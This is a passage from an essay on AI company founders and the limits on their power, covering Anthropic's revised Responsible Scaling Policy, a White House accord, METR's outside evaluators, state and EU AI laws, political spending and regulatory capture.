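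Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found no clear overall effect of feeling powerful on helping others. The effect depended on whether other people could see what participants did. Participants who felt powerful were more helpful than the rest by 0.75 of a standard deviation when observed, which is a large difference. They were less helpful by 0.37 of a standard deviation when unobserved, although the true difference there could be zero. Only 23 of the 106 results come from these two situations, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

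The people in these experiments were mostly unlike founders. Bendahan's leaders were students who had power for a short time, hadn't asked for it, and earned about $59 each in the longer experiment. Founders sought control, arranged to keep it and have had it for years. Because journalists and colleagues watch them, they may behave better than an anonymous student. But outsiders can't watch some of a company's most important decisions, such as how to use a model it hasn't released. The experiments can't show that power has made any particular founder worse, but they give us a reason not to rely on what a founder sincerely said before being tempted.

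Outsiders are also badly placed to judge a founder's character. A column in The Brussels Times, based on a *New Yorker* profile, repeats colleagues' accusations that Sam Altman bypassed safety protocols. Readers who have never worked with Altman can't tell whether the accusations are fair, just as they can't check what Dario Amodei's admirers say about Amodei. According to Management Issues' *Power corruption and testosterone*, Antonakis concluded from his experiment that those who govern organisations should limit leaders' power. In a founder-controlled company, the founders largely do the governing.

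### A policy the company can rewrite

Limits on founders differ most in who can remove them.

| Limit | Example | Who can remove or ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company |
| Unenforceable agreement | White House accord | Any company that signed |
| Outside evaluators | METR's staff at Anthropic | The company, though the evaluators can protest publicly |
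| Law | California, New York, Illinois, European Union | Legislators or courts |

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the earlier version defined levels of AI ability and the safeguards each level required. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company had to stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

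A policy of this kind has advantages over a law. A company can write it in technical detail, adopt it in weeks and correct it as researchers learn more. The policy can also change what the company does. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for biological weapons because the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the capability level at which its policy required them.

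In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) describes the new version as a voluntary framework that should make its decisions more transparent, and the company now relies more on published plans and risk reports. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

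In the story behind that phrase, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them. The rope would have been useless if he could untie it himself. Competition was the obvious pressure that would one day make Anthropic want to continue, and it already had strong competitors in 2023. A pledge to pause unless competitors were catching up would have been much weaker, but people would have known what Anthropic was promising.

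Some people had understood the policy as a binding commitment. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic writes that Anthropic employees said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company in advance, and that they presented it as an explicit commitment, unlike any vaguer promises the company might have made about not advancing AI's abilities. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic has broken this commitment, and that some now think no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

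That last conclusion goes too far, given what the policy did in 2025. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would have left everyone less safe, and it has since delayed training though no rule required it. But an employee who thinks the next delay is too short can no longer point to the old pledge, and competitors can cite Anthropic's reasons whenever they want to drop their own commitments.

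### An agreement without a penalty

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that the companies agreed to arrange independent evaluations. Associated Press and other outlets reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

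The accord has an advantage over a company's own policy because six companies accepted the same terms on the same day. Anthropic dropped its own pledge because its competitors hadn't made one. Mark Zuckerberg's company signed the accord even though he doubts that the industry needs to slow down. Founders now have less reason to fear that being careful will put their companies at a disadvantage, provided they can see that the others are being careful too. But if an auditor reports only to the board that hired it, the other five companies won't learn anything from the audit.

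The voluntary commitments that AI companies began making to the Biden White House in 2023 suggest how much to expect from such limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on this measure. A low score may mean that a company did the work without disclosing it, particularly in security, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept its commitments.

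A president can still put pressure on a company that breaks its word to him, because the government is a large customer. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how strong that pressure can be. But enforcement then depends on the president's preferences. Trump has rejected a slowdown, so he might overlook a company that broke the accord by racing and punish another for criticising him.

### Six people at Anthropic

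The third kind of limit lets outsiders see what a company is doing. The main example is the outside evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR had started. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, described OpenAI's version at that point only as a promise.

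Anthropic is creating three levels of access:

- **First level.** Evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- **Second level.** They receive more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic can require narrowly defined deletions, which the evaluators may dispute in public.
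- **Third level.** They work almost like employees and have similar rights to publish. Only METR has this level so far.

The right to dispute a deletion matters because Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a lot of control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic cut a lot of evidence from METR's November study, but the public at least knows it did.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports that security specialists disagreed about the arrangement. John Strand called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell thought it was better than nothing but wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with documents.

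How much that matters depends on the problem. Suppose the six can read a random tenth of the relevant records. They have only a 10% chance of finding a problem that appears in a single record. If the same problem appears in ten records, their chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A small team can therefore find a bad habit more easily than a single bad decision, such as one executive's secret instruction. But Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, so a worried employee can tell the team where to look.

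Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order the bank to change. METR can warn the public that Anthropic is about to release something dangerous, but it can't stop the release. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report is some evidence that it hasn't been too lenient so far.

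### What the law can require

A law still binds a founder who changes her mind. It also binds her competitors, which addresses the main reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its pledge, at least among companies the law can reach.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and not retaliate against employees who reveal serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The plan is legally binding while it is in force, but each developer writes its own and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

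New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsors wanted stricter terms, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois requires an audit, which addresses a weakness in California's approach, since a published plan is of little use if nobody outside the company checks whether staff follow it. The value of an audit depends on the auditor's access and independence, as with METR.

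The European Union can do more. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had powers to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and require safety measures. If necessary, it can restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, but it can't stop an American company from training the model in Texas. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more.

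The size of the fine matters because the companies are so large. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. A certain fine of $1 million wouldn't deter a founder who thought only about money. Three per cent of revenue is $1.5 billion, so that fine would deter her if she thought the chance of paying it was above

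500 million / 1.5 billion = 1/3.

Founders also care about their reputations and about staying out of court. Even a small fine comes with an official finding that the company broke the law, which customers, employees and other plaintiffs can use against it.

### Spending to shape the law

Founders can influence legislators, who can repeal the laws that limit them, so whether founders accept limits depends partly on how they treat the legislative process. Musk and Zuckerberg's threats to leave Delaware are an earlier example.

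Several AI companies and their leaders put money into the 2026 American elections. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The group wants a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

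By February 2026, Meta had committed about $65 million to groups supporting state candidates friendly to the AI industry. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group opposes overriding state laws unless there is a strong national law.

The amounts are large compared with ordinary lobbying. In 2025 Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million.

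People can reasonably prefer one national law to fifty state ones, because a developer would otherwise have to satisfy many authorities and a model released in Ohio affects people in Oregon. But a national framework limits founders only if Congress passes one with real requirements. Someone who spends money to block state laws before that happens is asking for a period with no rules, whatever he hopes will follow. Brockman also signed OpenAI's November complaint about the lack of common standards. He would be more convincing if he spent his political money supporting a particular national standard with inspections and penalties.

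Dobrygowski (2026), in *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play*, has a harsher explanation. He thinks some people in technology oppose regulation because they feel entitled to settle moral questions about AI in small groups before anyone else gets a say. That may be true of some founders, but a founder can also oppose a bill because it is badly written. Legislators need to hear from people who understand the technology, but a founder can tell them what she knows without spending millions to oppose the bill's sponsor.

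Anthropic's $20 million deserves the same scrutiny. Its preferred rules would require things it already does, so complying would cost its competitors more. The money also gives a private company influence over who writes the law, even if the company wants the law to be strict. Voters who dislike Leading the Future's spending for that reason should be uneasy about Anthropic's too. But Anthropic is spending money to support rules that would bind its own founders, whereas Leading the Future has spent money against the sponsor of a law that binds AI companies.

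### Do the rules protect the companies that want them?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening the public into supporting rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Such strategies exist in many industries, and they can work because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A rule that costs every developer $5 million a year takes 0.01% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million.

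Legislators can largely prevent this by exempting small companies. California's strictest duties apply only to developers that have revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A start-up with revenue of $10 million doesn't have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law would therefore be an ineffective way for Anthropic, which supported it, to crush start-ups.

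The objection has some merit, however. Legislators can lower a threshold later, when fewer people are paying attention. Large companies can also shape the technical standards that officials use, or support a weak law because it makes a strong one less likely. And an exemption for start-ups doesn't help a company such as xAI, which is big enough to face the rules but behind the leaders.

It helps to look at which companies a proposed rule would burden first. A leading company that wants to make a licence it already holds mandatory is asking for protection from competitors. If it asks for inspectors who could delay its own next model, it is accepting a risk that its smaller rivals don't face yet. Its motive may still be commercial, but that doesn't make the rule a bad one. Legislators should write the details themselves and hear from the companies that the rule would hurt.

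### Would it bind, and who could tell?

A reader can test any limit a founder accepts by asking whether it holds when it goes against her interests, and who could tell if it didn't. A limit may pass only one part of this test. METR can tell the public a good deal about Anthropic, but it can't make the company stop. The trustees who choose some of Anthropic's directors have some power to act, but the public might never find out if they privately gave in to the founders.

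The experiments partly support both halves. Most leaders in Bendahan's study broke their own standard when doing so became profitable enough, and in Zhu's review powerful people were more helpful when others could see them. If a founder is right to be sure of her own character, she loses little by accepting the test, because the limit will rarely stop her from doing what she wants.

Suppose Beth offers the hospitals three limits. She will appoint an ethics board, publicly promise to report every serious fault within a week, and leave a copy of her program with an independent company. If an inspector chosen by the hospitals finds that she hid a fault, the contract requires the company to give them the copy. They could then hire another firm to run the program without her.

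Beth can dismiss the ethics board when it annoys her. If she breaks her promise about faults, the hospitals may never know, because only she can see the faults. Under the third limit, she loses nothing unless she hides a fault, in which case she loses her monopoly. The inspector can tell whether she has hidden one, and she can't cancel the contract without the hospitals' agreement. Software customers already make arrangements of this kind, known as escrow, in case a supplier goes bankrupt, and Beth could sign one without waiting for legislation.
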